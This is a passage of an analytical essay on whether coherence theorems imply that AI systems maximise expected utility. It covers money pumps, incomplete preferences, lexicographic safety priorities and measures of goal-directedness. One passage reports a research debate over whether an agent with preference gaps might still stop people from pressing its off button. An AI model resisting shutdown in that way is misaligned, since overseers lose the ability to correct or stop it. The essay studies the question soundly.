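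The claim that training makes behaviour more consistent has some mathematical support. Karwowski and Douglas (2026), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, study models that learn to continue records of behaviour one step at a time. Asking such a model to continue a record as though it will end in success turns the model into a policy. But each of its choices reflects how whoever produced the original records tended to continue, not how the model itself will continue. For example, it might avoid a strong chess opening because the recorded players usually played the follow-up badly. Karwowski and Douglas call this mismatch incoherence, and prove that further reinforcement learning on the model's own actions reduces it and increases the reward the model earns. This supports the idea that training makes a model better at pursuing whatever the reward measures, but it doesn't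 show whether the reward measures only final outcomes.

Byrnes illustrated the missing premise with a pretend stock market for a class of teenagers. The pupils don't care how much money they finish with, and trade only to make the prices match numbers they find funny. Easy profits will remain available, and no theorem about rational traders will hold. Another commenter answered that these pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the market to traders who behave consistently.

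That answer works if at least one pupil wants the money and if pupils who run out can no longer affect prices. Training on outcomes meets the corresponding conditions, because a policy that wastes opportunities scores lower and the training process replaces it. It is less clear whether this happens to an AI system already in use. Its customers may keep paying for a system that does slightly worse because it follows their rules, just as employers don't usually replace honest staff with people who would make them more money through fraud.

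### What evidence would settle it

If an AI system cares only about outcomes, its choice between two outcomes should not depend on how it has to reach them. Researchers could test this with the warehouse system. They would first write down what counts as an outcome, as economists do with goods, so that nobody can redefine it later to explain away a surprising result. The list might include when each parcel arrives and what delivery costs. Then they would repeatedly offer the system a fast delivery and a slow one at the same cost, varying only what the system must do to achieve them. In some trials the fast delivery would require nothing unusual, and in others the system would have to misreport the parcel's weight to the courier.

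A system that picks the fast delivery every time behaves as the premise predicts. One that switches to the slow delivery when the fast one requires a lie is more like Bob. But it may have switched because it didn't realise the lie would work, so researchers would need to check that it predicts the results of its options correctly before treating its inconsistent choice as evidence of what it cares about.

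Researchers could then increase the benefit of lying. If the system refuses to lie to save an hour but agrees to lie to save a week, it is trading the rule off against the outcome, and in important cases it will act much as if only outcomes mattered. If it still refuses when the difference in outcomes is enormous, treating it as a maximiser of outcomes would give the wrong prediction in the cases that matter most.

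To test Yudkowsky's claim about selection, researchers would have to vary the training, for example by grading some copies of a model only on final results and others partly on the steps they take. The claim implies that the copies graded only on results will come to care less about the route, and that more of this training will strengthen the effect. Testing the copies on tasks unlike their training would be even more informative. If those graded only on results ignore the route there too, training on outcomes has supplied the premise that Byrnes asks for. If they ignore it only in familiar tasks, Yudkowsky is right about selection, but the effect doesn't extend to new situations, which the argument about advanced AI requires it to do.

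## Whether an agent loses anything by breaking the axioms

Selection by a grader could push AI systems towards maximising expected utility. So could the systems' own interests, if every agent that breaks the axioms ends up worse off as a result. Without some such pressure, a framework's inability to represent certain preferences is no reason to think that AI systems won't have them.

Yudkowsky's argument that agents are pushed toward obeying the axioms starts with small losses. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a person with circular preferences among pizza toppings loses only a cent by swapping. But swapping is a dominated strategy, because refusing every swap would have left the person strictly better off.

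Trading at inconsistent rates has the same effect. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. Similarly, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible might spend $1 million on a transplant that saves one life and turn down ten dialysis machines that cost $100,000 each and save three lives each. The machines would have saved 29 more people for the same money. Apart from complications about purchases too large for the budget, an administrator who avoids such mistakes acts as if a life had a fixed price, even if they would never name one.

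Yudkowsky concludes that an agent whose choices don't fit expected utility must be throwing away something it wants. A large family of theorems is meant to support this.

### Money pumps and foresight

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend the axioms one at a time.

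| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate prefers post A to B and B to C, because the preferred post in each pair is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. But the candidate prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. Starting from A, the candidate pays the dean $20 to move to C, $20 to move to B, and $20 to move back to A, losing $60 in total.

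A candidate who knows the offers in advance can avoid this by reasoning backwards. They would accept the last trade, so accepting the second would take them back to A. They prefer C to A, so they stop at C, having paid $20 for something they wanted more.

Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean first offers to leave the candidate alone for $20. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B in exchange for A, and if they refuse that too, C in exchange for A. The candidate would accept C at the end, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The first offer is then a choice between A minus $20 and B. If the candidate prefers A to B by more than $20, their foresight now leads them to pay the dean to keep a contract they already had.

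A similar money pump works against some people who break the independence axiom. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They hold a ticket with a two-in-three chance of reaching a coin toss for $3 million, which makes a one-in-three chance overall. If they reach the toss, an exploiter will offer them $1 million in place of it, unless they pay $100 now. They know they would accept, which would turn their ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million. So they pay $100 to keep a ticket they could have kept by not paying and then refusing the $1 million.

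### What the cited theorems prove

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that the coherence argument relies on a false premise, which is that certain theorems show an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley went through the cited theorems and found that none of them shows this.

| Result | What it proves | Why it isn't enough |
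|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Some utility function represents the preferences exactly when they satisfy the axioms | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Other axioms also lead to expected utility, and Savage's yield the agent's probabilities too | The same |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss exactly when its degrees of belief, or its way of updating them, break certain rules | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
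| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | The same |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Thornley traces the premise to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from the assumption that an agent has no vulnerabilities, instead of from axioms. The paper overlooked completeness by treating any preferences without cycles as a ranking of every option.

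Gustafsson's pumps come closest to filling the gap, but Thornley points out that their conclusions aren't theorems, because they depend on debatable assumptions about how agents choose. The pumps for full transitivity, the standard version of independence and continuity also assume completeness. The two pumps above don't, so there is still a case against circular preferences and some violations of independence without completeness.

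One critic replied to Thornley that every theorem has assumptions, and offered a small coherence theorem as a counterexample. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for moving from any possible world to any other, and no round trip costs it money overall. If it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, it must demand money to move back to world 1, or the round trip would cost it money. Thornley accepted the proof but answered that it only rules out cycles in the agent's preferences, which falls far short of showing that the agent maximises expected utility. The proof also assumes that the agent has a price for every move, and so that its preferences have no gaps.

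The critic also thought it unfair to fault people for leaving an assumption out of a plain-English summary. The complete class theorem does link dominated strategies to expected utility, for agents with complete and transitive preferences. The critic is right that summaries leave things out, but the assumption missing here, that preferences are complete, is the one in dispute. If an advanced AI could have incomplete preferences and lose nothing by it, the coherence argument fails. By the end, the two agreed on nearly all the facts and disagreed mainly about whether anyone had made a serious mistake.

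### Preferences with gaps

The economist Robert Aumann published a version of utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) proves that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms replaces the single expected utility with a set of expected utilities. The agent then prefers one option to another only if every expected utility in the set ranks it higher. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) calls completeness dubious even as a standard for rational people.

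Having a gap is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. In Thornley's example, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that. Suppose they have two utility functions, where one assigns 100 to the egg and 60 to the album, and the other does the reverse. If a dollar is worth 1 on both, the two functions still rank the options differently after a dollar is added to the egg.

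The simplest money pump against such a person consists of two offers, both of which they know about in advance:

1. They have the egg and may swap it for the album. They don't prefer the egg, so nothing in their preferences stops them.
2. They may then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. They don't prefer the album to that either, so they may swap again.

If they accept both offers, they pay a dollar for an egg they already had. But their preferences don't force them to accept either offer, whereas the candidate's preferences forced the payment to the dean.

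Thornley suggests that an agent can remove even the possibility of a loss by never choosing an option worse than one it turned down earlier. An agent that has given up the egg won't accept the egg minus a dollar, so it keeps the album.

The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences. Suppose it forbids an option P because the agent turned down something better, X. Anything worse than P is also worse than X, so the rule forbids that too, and the agent never has to choose something worse than P to avoid P. It could get stuck only if the rule forbade every remaining option, and an agent that looks ahead would have taken X before that happened. This argument assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and that it knows which offers are coming. If it doesn't know, it may lose out, but because of its ignorance rather than the gaps in its preferences.

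### Whether earlier options should matter

Gustafsson describes a money pump that is supposed to force the loss. The agent again starts with the egg and knows all the offers in advance.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg minus $1 | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Egg minus $2 | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Album | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Album minus $1 | Egg |

The pump relies on a principle of caution that tells the agent to accept a sure thing if refusing might lead to something worse and can't lead to anything better. At offer 4 the agent might choose either option, so refusing offer 3 risks getting the album minus a dollar. Refusing also can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the album, so the agent would accept the album at offer 3. At offer 2 it might then choose either the egg minus $2 or the album. By the same reasoning, it accepts offer 1 and pays a dollar for its own egg.

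Thornley's rule also blocks this pump. An agent that has refused the egg minus $1 won't accept the egg minus $2, and one that has refused the album won't accept the album minus $1. Refusing offer 1 can therefore lead only to the egg or the album, so a cautious agent no longer has to pay.

The disagreement is over the assumption that only the options still ahead can affect whether a choice is rational, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. If so, the egg the agent gave up earlier should no longer matter. Gustafsson also objects to agents that stick to a plan when they would prefer to abandon it, but that objection doesn't apply to Thornley's rule, which settles only choices where the agent has no preference.

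Separability is plausible as a standard for rational people. It is odd for two people with the same album and the same tastes to respond differently to the same offer because one of them used to own an egg. But the coherence argument makes a prediction about machines, and a machine can keep a list of what it has turned down. The prediction also requires that the loss actually occur in some situation. Gustafsson's argument doesn't require this, because it assumes that preferences are irrational if they would lead to trouble in even one possible situation, however unlikely.

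### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, generalizes this idea. An agent is invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it to. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent chooses a currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan beat at an earlier stage. An agent that follows this rule is invulnerable if its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

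The proofs cover agents that simply head for the best outcome they can see and agents that predict their own later choices. Both results also hold under uncertainty, though for the first kind of agent, the chance of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The decision problem can be any size.

Such an agent might still end up behaving as if its preferences were complete. Suppose it turns down the egg plus a dollar in favour of the album, and is then unexpectedly offered the plain egg in exchange for the album. The rule forbids the swap, so the agent behaves as if it preferred the album to the egg. Petersen proves a limit on this effect for problems without chance events. If the options fall into groups such that the agent can compare any two in the same group but none in different groups, it always remains free to choose any group's best option. In this example, it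 could still choose either the egg plus a dollar or the album.

Thornley wants to use gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off. If a system has no preference between being switched off sooner and later, it has no reason to use resources to influence the timing. In the comments under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete. If nobody presses the off button in that plan, the agent may prevent people from pressing it. Petersen answers that the agent should be judged by which plans it regarded as acceptable, since that shows which changes it doesn't mind. Petersen adds that Thornley's proposal contains further rules against interfering with the button. But Petersen hadn't yet worked out how an agent with all of these rules would behave, so it remained open whether such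 an agent would interfere with the button.

The theorems do establish the narrower point that incomplete preferences need not make an agent worse off. Someone could still argue that training is more likely to produce an agent with complete preferences, because such an agent is simpler and needs no special rule to avoid dominated strategies. But that is a guess about training, and no theorem about dominated strategies supports it.

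Suppose a coin toss decides the prize in each of two boxes. Box 1 gives the egg on heads and the album on tails. Box 2 gives the album plus a dollar on heads and the egg plus a dollar on tails. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that the agent should prefer box 2, because it offers the same chances of the same prizes with a dollar added to each, even though the agent has no preference between the boxes' prizes whichever way the coin lands. Box 2 also has the higher average under both utility functions from earlier, at 81 compared with 80 for box 1.

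### Putting safety before speed

Preferences that violate only the continuity axiom still have a utility, as Melvin Hausner proved in 1954, but this utility is a list of numbers that the agent compares in order of priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* adds an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of one particular unsafe outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble. If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, the list needs only two numbers.

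Suppose a delivery robot has three routes and the unsafe outcome is injuring someone.

| Route | Chance of injury | Average minutes if nobody is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.2% | 10 |
| Main road | 0.1% | 20 |
| Canal path | 0.1% | 25 |

The robot rejects the shortcut because it is riskier, and then chooses the main road over the canal path because the main road is faster. It would still reject the shortcut if the main road took ten hours.

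A robot that acts step by step also needs a way to build up these numbers from rewards. If preferences about the future don't depend on the past, the utility of a safe event e followed by a future τ, where e doesn't end the run, is

u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ))

Here u₁ is minus the chance of injury, so 1 + u₁ is the chance that nobody gets hurt. A step's reward counts only if nobody gets hurt. Suppose the rest of a journey has a 10% risk of injury and takes ten minutes if all goes well. With a reward of −1 per minute and no discounting, its utility is (−0.1, −9). Adding a minute at the start gives (−0.1, 0.9 × −1 − 9), or (−0.1, −9.9), where −9.9 is 90% of the −11 for an eleven-minute journey without injury.

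Planning with ordered rewards is in some ways as straightforward as planning with ordinary ones. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves that one policy without randomness or memory is best from every starting state. When a designer instead maximises one reward subject to a limit on another, the best policy may need to randomise or may depend on where the agent starts. However, the proof assumes that every multiplier on the future is below 1, and in the formula above the risk carries over in full. The guarantee therefore applies to the robot only if the designer discounts later injuries at least slightly. (If the number of steps is fixed, the robot can instead work backwards from the end.)

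Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump against such an agent. Suppose money is the robot's second priority and someone offers to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of injury for £100. The robot pays, and it would pay the same to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. The seller gives up almost nothing, and Gustafsson considers this nearly as irrational as paying for nothing. But the robot does get something it values above any amount of money, so its strategy isn't dominated.

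The robot gives up nearly all of its concern for speed. Two real routes hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so the second number would almost never affect its choice. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* acknowledges that goals with strict priorities may be uncommon in practice. A finite list of choices also couldn't prove that the robot has such priorities, because a single utility with a large enough penalty for injury would produce the same choices.

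### Coherence as a pressure on real preferences

Shah showed that any behavior an agent shows fits some utility function. Grace replies that this matters less than it seems, because an agent can look coherent from outside without being coherent. Suppose an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one that costs $7 and includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for a membership whose extra classes the user can't attend. An observer could explain these choices by supposing that the assistant likes agreeing to things. But if it wants the user to have both a good membership and more money, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

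The pressure could work in three ways. The assistant might revise its own preferences, its developers or their training process might make it more consistent, or more consistent rivals might replace it. Shah's argument doesn't rule out any of these, because it concerns what is logically possible, whereas Grace asks what is likely.

Grace also expects that the pressure will favour goals. If an agent gives anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one exact sequence of trades, the way the twitching robot wants one exact sequence of twitches. A consistent agent also pursues its goals more effectively because it wastes less. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that people are still inconsistent about the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

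In the discussion, Shah largely agreed. He had objected to the step from being intelligent to having any goals at all, whereas Grace's argument is about how weak goals become stronger. Another participant suggested that an agent might find an easy way to avoid a particular money pump instead of making its preferences coherent. Thornley's rule does this in general for preference gaps, preventing the loss while leaving the gaps in place. So the pressure Grace describes is more plausible for circular preferences than for incomplete ones.

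Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that nobody can yet say what it means for a real system to have incoherent preferences inside it. Grace gives the example of two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree on where to go. The cars behave alike for now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument. Ngo replies that Grace's attempt to define a preference describes a tendency to favour certain outcomes across many circumstances, which is again a fact about behaviour.

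Ngo compares utility to the health points of video game characters. One can prove theorems about health points, which resemble something real because people do die if they take too much damage. Such a score might even help a doctor decide which patients to treat first. But it wouldn't help anyone design an artificial liver, which requires knowledge of cells and tissues. Ngo thinks utility is similarly unhelpful for understanding how an AI system's goals work.

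This objection doesn't refute the gym example, but the assistant counts as wasting money only because Grace stipulates what it wants. For a trained network, someone would have to find out what it wants, and its purchases alone wouldn't be enough to show that.

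## Whether simplicity can tell real goals from invented ones

Shah's utility function fits any policy because it contains the policy. One way to exclude it is to accept a goal as an explanation only if the goal is shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested a version of this test that draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Kosoy thinks this stance is useful only if it compresses the behaviour. Kosoy also suggests letting rewards depend on the state of the environment but not on the agent's own actions.

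### What a short goal saves

Suppose a robot works in a warehouse of a million squares, with shelves in the way, and always takes a shortest route to its charger. An observer has a map and wants to write down the robot's policy. With four possible moves, a table takes 2 bits per square, or 2 million bits. The observer could instead describe the policy by its goal, using a route-finding program of perhaps 10,000 bits and another 20 bits for the charger's location. In a warehouse of 100 squares, the table would need only 200 bits, so it would be shorter than the description that uses the goal.

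To write down Shah's utility function in the same way, the observer must say which move earns 1 on each square. This repeats the table and adds an instruction to take the move that earns most, so the description is slightly longer than the table alone. Most policies have no description much shorter than their table. Fewer than one table in a thousand has a description that saves more than 10 bits, because there are far fewer descriptions that short than there are tables.

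However, a short description needn't mention a goal. If the twitching robot's random number generator is a small program, a few hundred bits might predict a million twitches. A description that uses a goal therefore has to do better than the best rival description, which may be much shorter than a table.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make this comparison with Bayes' rule, starting from three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. For a neural network that plays Go well, "it wants to win" is a shorter description than the network's long list of arbitrary-looking numbers.

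In their terms, a device responds to its inputs by a fixed rule, perhaps with some randomness, while an agent takes the best action for some goal except for occasional mistakes. Let M_d be the probability that the device hypothesis gives to the observed actions, averaged over all the rules it allows, and let M_g be the same for the agent hypothesis and its goals. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, then

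P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device's move could depend only on its last move and on what was in front of it, which still allows about 280 trillion deterministic rules. The agent had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The scores below are minus the natural logarithm of each probability, so lower is better, and a score lower by 1 means the actions are about 2.7 times as probable.

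| Behaviour | Score as a device | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

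These verdicts mostly match intuition, but they depend on what each hypothesis allows. The triangle that switches balloons counts as an agent only if the agent hypothesis lets goals change. Otherwise its score as an agent is 92.1, and the device hypothesis scores better. For the random triangle, the formula gives an 8% chance that it is an agent, but neither hypothesis describes it well. Treating the four moves as equally likely would have scored 138.6.

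Orseau and colleagues also consider a general version that covers every computable rule, in which each extra bit in a rule's shortest program halves its prior probability. This creates a problem, because some of the devices are now programs that plan. Any agent can be described as a device by adding the code for a planner. However long the observer watches, the agent hypothesis can therefore never be favored over the device hypothesis by more than a fixed factor, which depends on the length of that code.

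Their remedy is to count computing time as well as length, which penalises devices that plan. But the planning time in the agent hypothesis still isn't counted, so everything may look like an agent. They therefore suggest counting each bit of the goal's description twice. That may work, but the theory doesn't explain why the right number is two.

### Separating the goal from the planner

The agents in this comparison make only random mistakes. People also make systematic ones, so inferring a person's goals also requires working out how that person pursues them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether simplicity could identify both at once.

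They define a planner as anything that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer already knows the whole policy and looks for a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) is that policy. Several pairs fit the warehouse robot perfectly:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finds the best route | 1 at the charger |
| Finds the worst route | −1 at the charger |
| Takes whichever move pays most immediately | 1 for each move the robot actually makes |
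| Follows the robot's policy whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere |

The third pair is Shah's construction. Armstrong and Mindermann compare such pairs by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs something. Running any planner on its reward produces the policy, so the policy can't be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits it. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into the third or fourth pair, so the complexity of both is within a small constant of the simplest pair's. The second pair is about as simple as the first, since it only adds two minus signs.

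This is consistent with the saving of nearly 2 million bits, because that saving came from comparing the goal with a table, and a table isn't the shortest way to write Shah's function. A shorter definition is "1 for whatever move lies on the best route to the charger", which uses the same route-finding program and is barely longer than the intended goal. Compression shows that a short description of the robot should mention the charger, but not that the robot's reward is about the charger.

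Kosoy's restriction to rewards on states rules out the third pair but not the second or the fourth. The second is the most worrying, because a machine that tried to help someone by maximising the negative of their reward would do as much harm as it could.

In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a full house at poker, and only four tens would beat it. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and call because the cards make four tens unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and call because his confidence suggests he has them. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. An observer could tell which reward she has if they could read the steps of her reasoning and knew what each step referred to.

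For people, they argue, the intended pair is more complex than the simplest pairs, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's irrationality would contain many such details. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, including the Allais choices, so a person's policy doesn't determine the account of their irrationality. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it has little force for a robot that takes the best route.

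Considering computing time as well as simplicity doesn't help us tell the real goal from invented ones here, because the fourth pair runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because one could use the third pair in some parts of the warehouse and the fourth in others, and adjust the balance at will.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to bring in assumptions that behaviour can't supply, and that seems right. Nobody believes that the robot is trying to avoid its charger and failing every time. We reject that hypothesis because we know how people build robots, not because of its length.

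### The choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could invent a programming language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the intended pair and everything else takes a very long description.

The standard reply is that translation has a bounded cost. If a translator from language 2 to language 1 takes c bits, then for every object x

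K₁(x) ≤ K₂(x) + c

where K₁ and K₂ are the lengths of the shortest descriptions in the two languages. Commenters under *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* argued about how much this helps. One said that a preference for one exact history of the universe would take an astronomical number of bits to state. A language that made it short would need an equally long translator, so no physical system could use that language. Another replied that two languages with a short translator can still assign very different probabilities.

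Both points are correct, but they apply to different cases. Although a 100-bit translator is about as long as 12 characters of text, 100 bits change a hypothesis's probability by a factor of about 10³⁰ if each bit halves it. A modest change of language can therefore change how the four pairs above rank, since they differ by only a few lines of code, but it can't make a 2-million-bit table simpler than a 10,000-bit description of the robot.

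### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues measure how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. They don't measure the length of the goal.

For this they need to know what pursuing a goal looks like at every level of skill. Given a utility function U, they take each average utility that some policy could achieve, and find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies are the models. The maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π is the score of the model that predicts it best:

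MEG_U(π) = max over models m of E_π[ Σ ( ln m(a | s) − ln(1/k) ) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions. In each one, a is the action it takes, s is what it observes, and k is the number of actions available. E_π is the average over what happens when the agent follows π.

In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes one way. Utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Each model then goes towards the cheese with probability

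e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β measures how strongly the goal guides the choice. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The model with β = ln 2 does so too, and predicts the mouse best. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, while random guessing gets ln ½, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two actions.

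Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, because the best β halves. Reversing the sign also leaves it unchanged, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues say one could give a negative score to policies that do worse than chance. Without that change, the measure shows that the cheese matters to the mouse's choices but not whether the mouse wants it. This is the ambiguity between the first two pairs in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

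The score is 0 for a random policy and for any utility the agent can't affect. Its upper limit rises with the number of decisions, since a longer record can contain more evidence. For ten choices between two actions, the limit is 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect one thing only through another, it is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate thing as towards the final one. An observer can therefore look for signs of long-term goals in how the agent affects what happens sooner.

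If the goal is unknown, the observer chooses which variables it might concern and takes the highest score that any utility function of those variables gets. The choice of variables largely determines the score. In the two-state cycle, the agent never affects which state comes next, so every policy scores 0 for goals about states. If goals may concern the agent's action in each state, all four deterministic policies get the maximum score, for the same reason that Shah's function fits them. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and avoid it by leaving the agent's actions out of the variables.

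### Two experiments beside a cliff

The measure was tested on a small grid where the agent must reach a goal in the far corner while wind pushes it towards a cliff. The goal is worth 10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1. One experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal, and measured the best policy for each version. The third column uses the best-fitting utility function that a neural network could find.

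| Length of the goal in squares | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues explain that success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying, because more policies succeed. The score for the actual reward does fall at first, though it rises again for the largest goal. The last column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest part of the goal, so a narrower goal predicts its behaviour better. (In the first row, the search did worse than the actual reward, which can happen because it finds only a lower bound.)

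In the other experiment, the agent made random mistakes. At a mistake rate of 10%, the score was 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best utility found. At 50%, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9. The drop to 2.4 is surprisingly large for an agent that takes the best action nine times out of ten. It probably occurs because, in the models, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, whereas this agent was as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. An agent that has a goal can therefore score low because its mistakes don't fit the model.

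### Sampling goals at random

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, bring simplicity back in a form that is easier to compute, and describe their measure as close to a simplified version of Kosoy's. They compare two ways of generating a policy. One picks a policy at random, and the other picks a reward function at random and then finds a policy that is optimal, or nearly optimal, for it. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio

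G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

The earlier three-state world, with one decision and 27 deterministic policies, illustrates this. If the final states get random values, one of them is almost certainly the best, and the optimal policy goes there from every start. Three policies go to the same state from every start. Each has probability 1/3 under the first method and 1/27 under the second, so its G is 9, while G is 0 for the other 24 policies. But if each move gets its own random reward, all 27 policies are equally likely to be optimal and G is 1 for every one, so here too the differences in G come from restricting rewards to states.

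Xu and Rivera favour simple goals by giving rewards to only a few states or transitions and almost nothing to the rest. This is a rough substitute for favouring goals with short descriptions. For example, "be as far east as possible" is a short description, but the goal gives a different reward to every column of a grid.

In larger worlds they can't calculate G directly, so they train a classifier to tell which method produced a policy. If it is 90% sure that the policy came from a random reward, G is 0.9/0.1, or 9. They tried this on 10,000 random worlds with ten states and four actions, where the agent could always stay put. Whether a policy stayed put was the most useful clue, followed by how many other states it could reach. Policies with high ratings tended to keep moving and to keep many other states within reach. That pattern may be typical of agents with random goals, but the classifier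 would presumably underrate an agent that had already reached its goal.

### Cheese, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. Several of their objections to MEG alter the mouse example. If there is no cheese, every strategy is equally good, so random wandering looks the same as searching. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random behaviour is again optimal. They think these cases show that the definition is too permissive, or at least that its result depends on how one sets up the model.

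The measure handles both the missing cheese and the black hole well. If every policy gets the same average utility, the most random way to achieve it is to choose at random, so that is the only model and every mouse scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that when the cheese is missing, 0 is also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is true, but it doesn't matter if the score measures evidence, because nothing the mouse could do would be evidence that it wants cheese. The black hole is a problem only if the observer lets utility depend on the route the mouse takes to it.

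Their question about how finely to define a goal is harder. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. These three goals predict the same behaviour in the original grid, but an observer could tell them apart by changing the cheese or feeding the mouse first. However, each goal has variants that only more tests would distinguish, and no experimenter can run every test.

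Another objection is that MEG treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment. If the environment includes a second mouse, this works when that mouse follows a fixed policy, but not when it adjusts to what the first one does. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of options.

Looking inside the system may not avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and found that a second program couldn't tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. They infer that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. The result is weak evidence about agents, because a network that sorts points into two groups doesn't act to bring about an outcome.

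Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these scores describe how well a model fits a system, and would rather study behaviour in realistic simulations with several agents. MacDermott and colleagues already accept much of this. They follow Dennett in asking whether a goal is useful for prediction, and warn that a low score may only mean that the observer chose the wrong variables. A score that depends on the observer's choices can still be right or wrong once those choices are fixed, just as the result of a coherence test can be right or wrong once the list of outcomes is fixed.

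### What an optimal policy reveals

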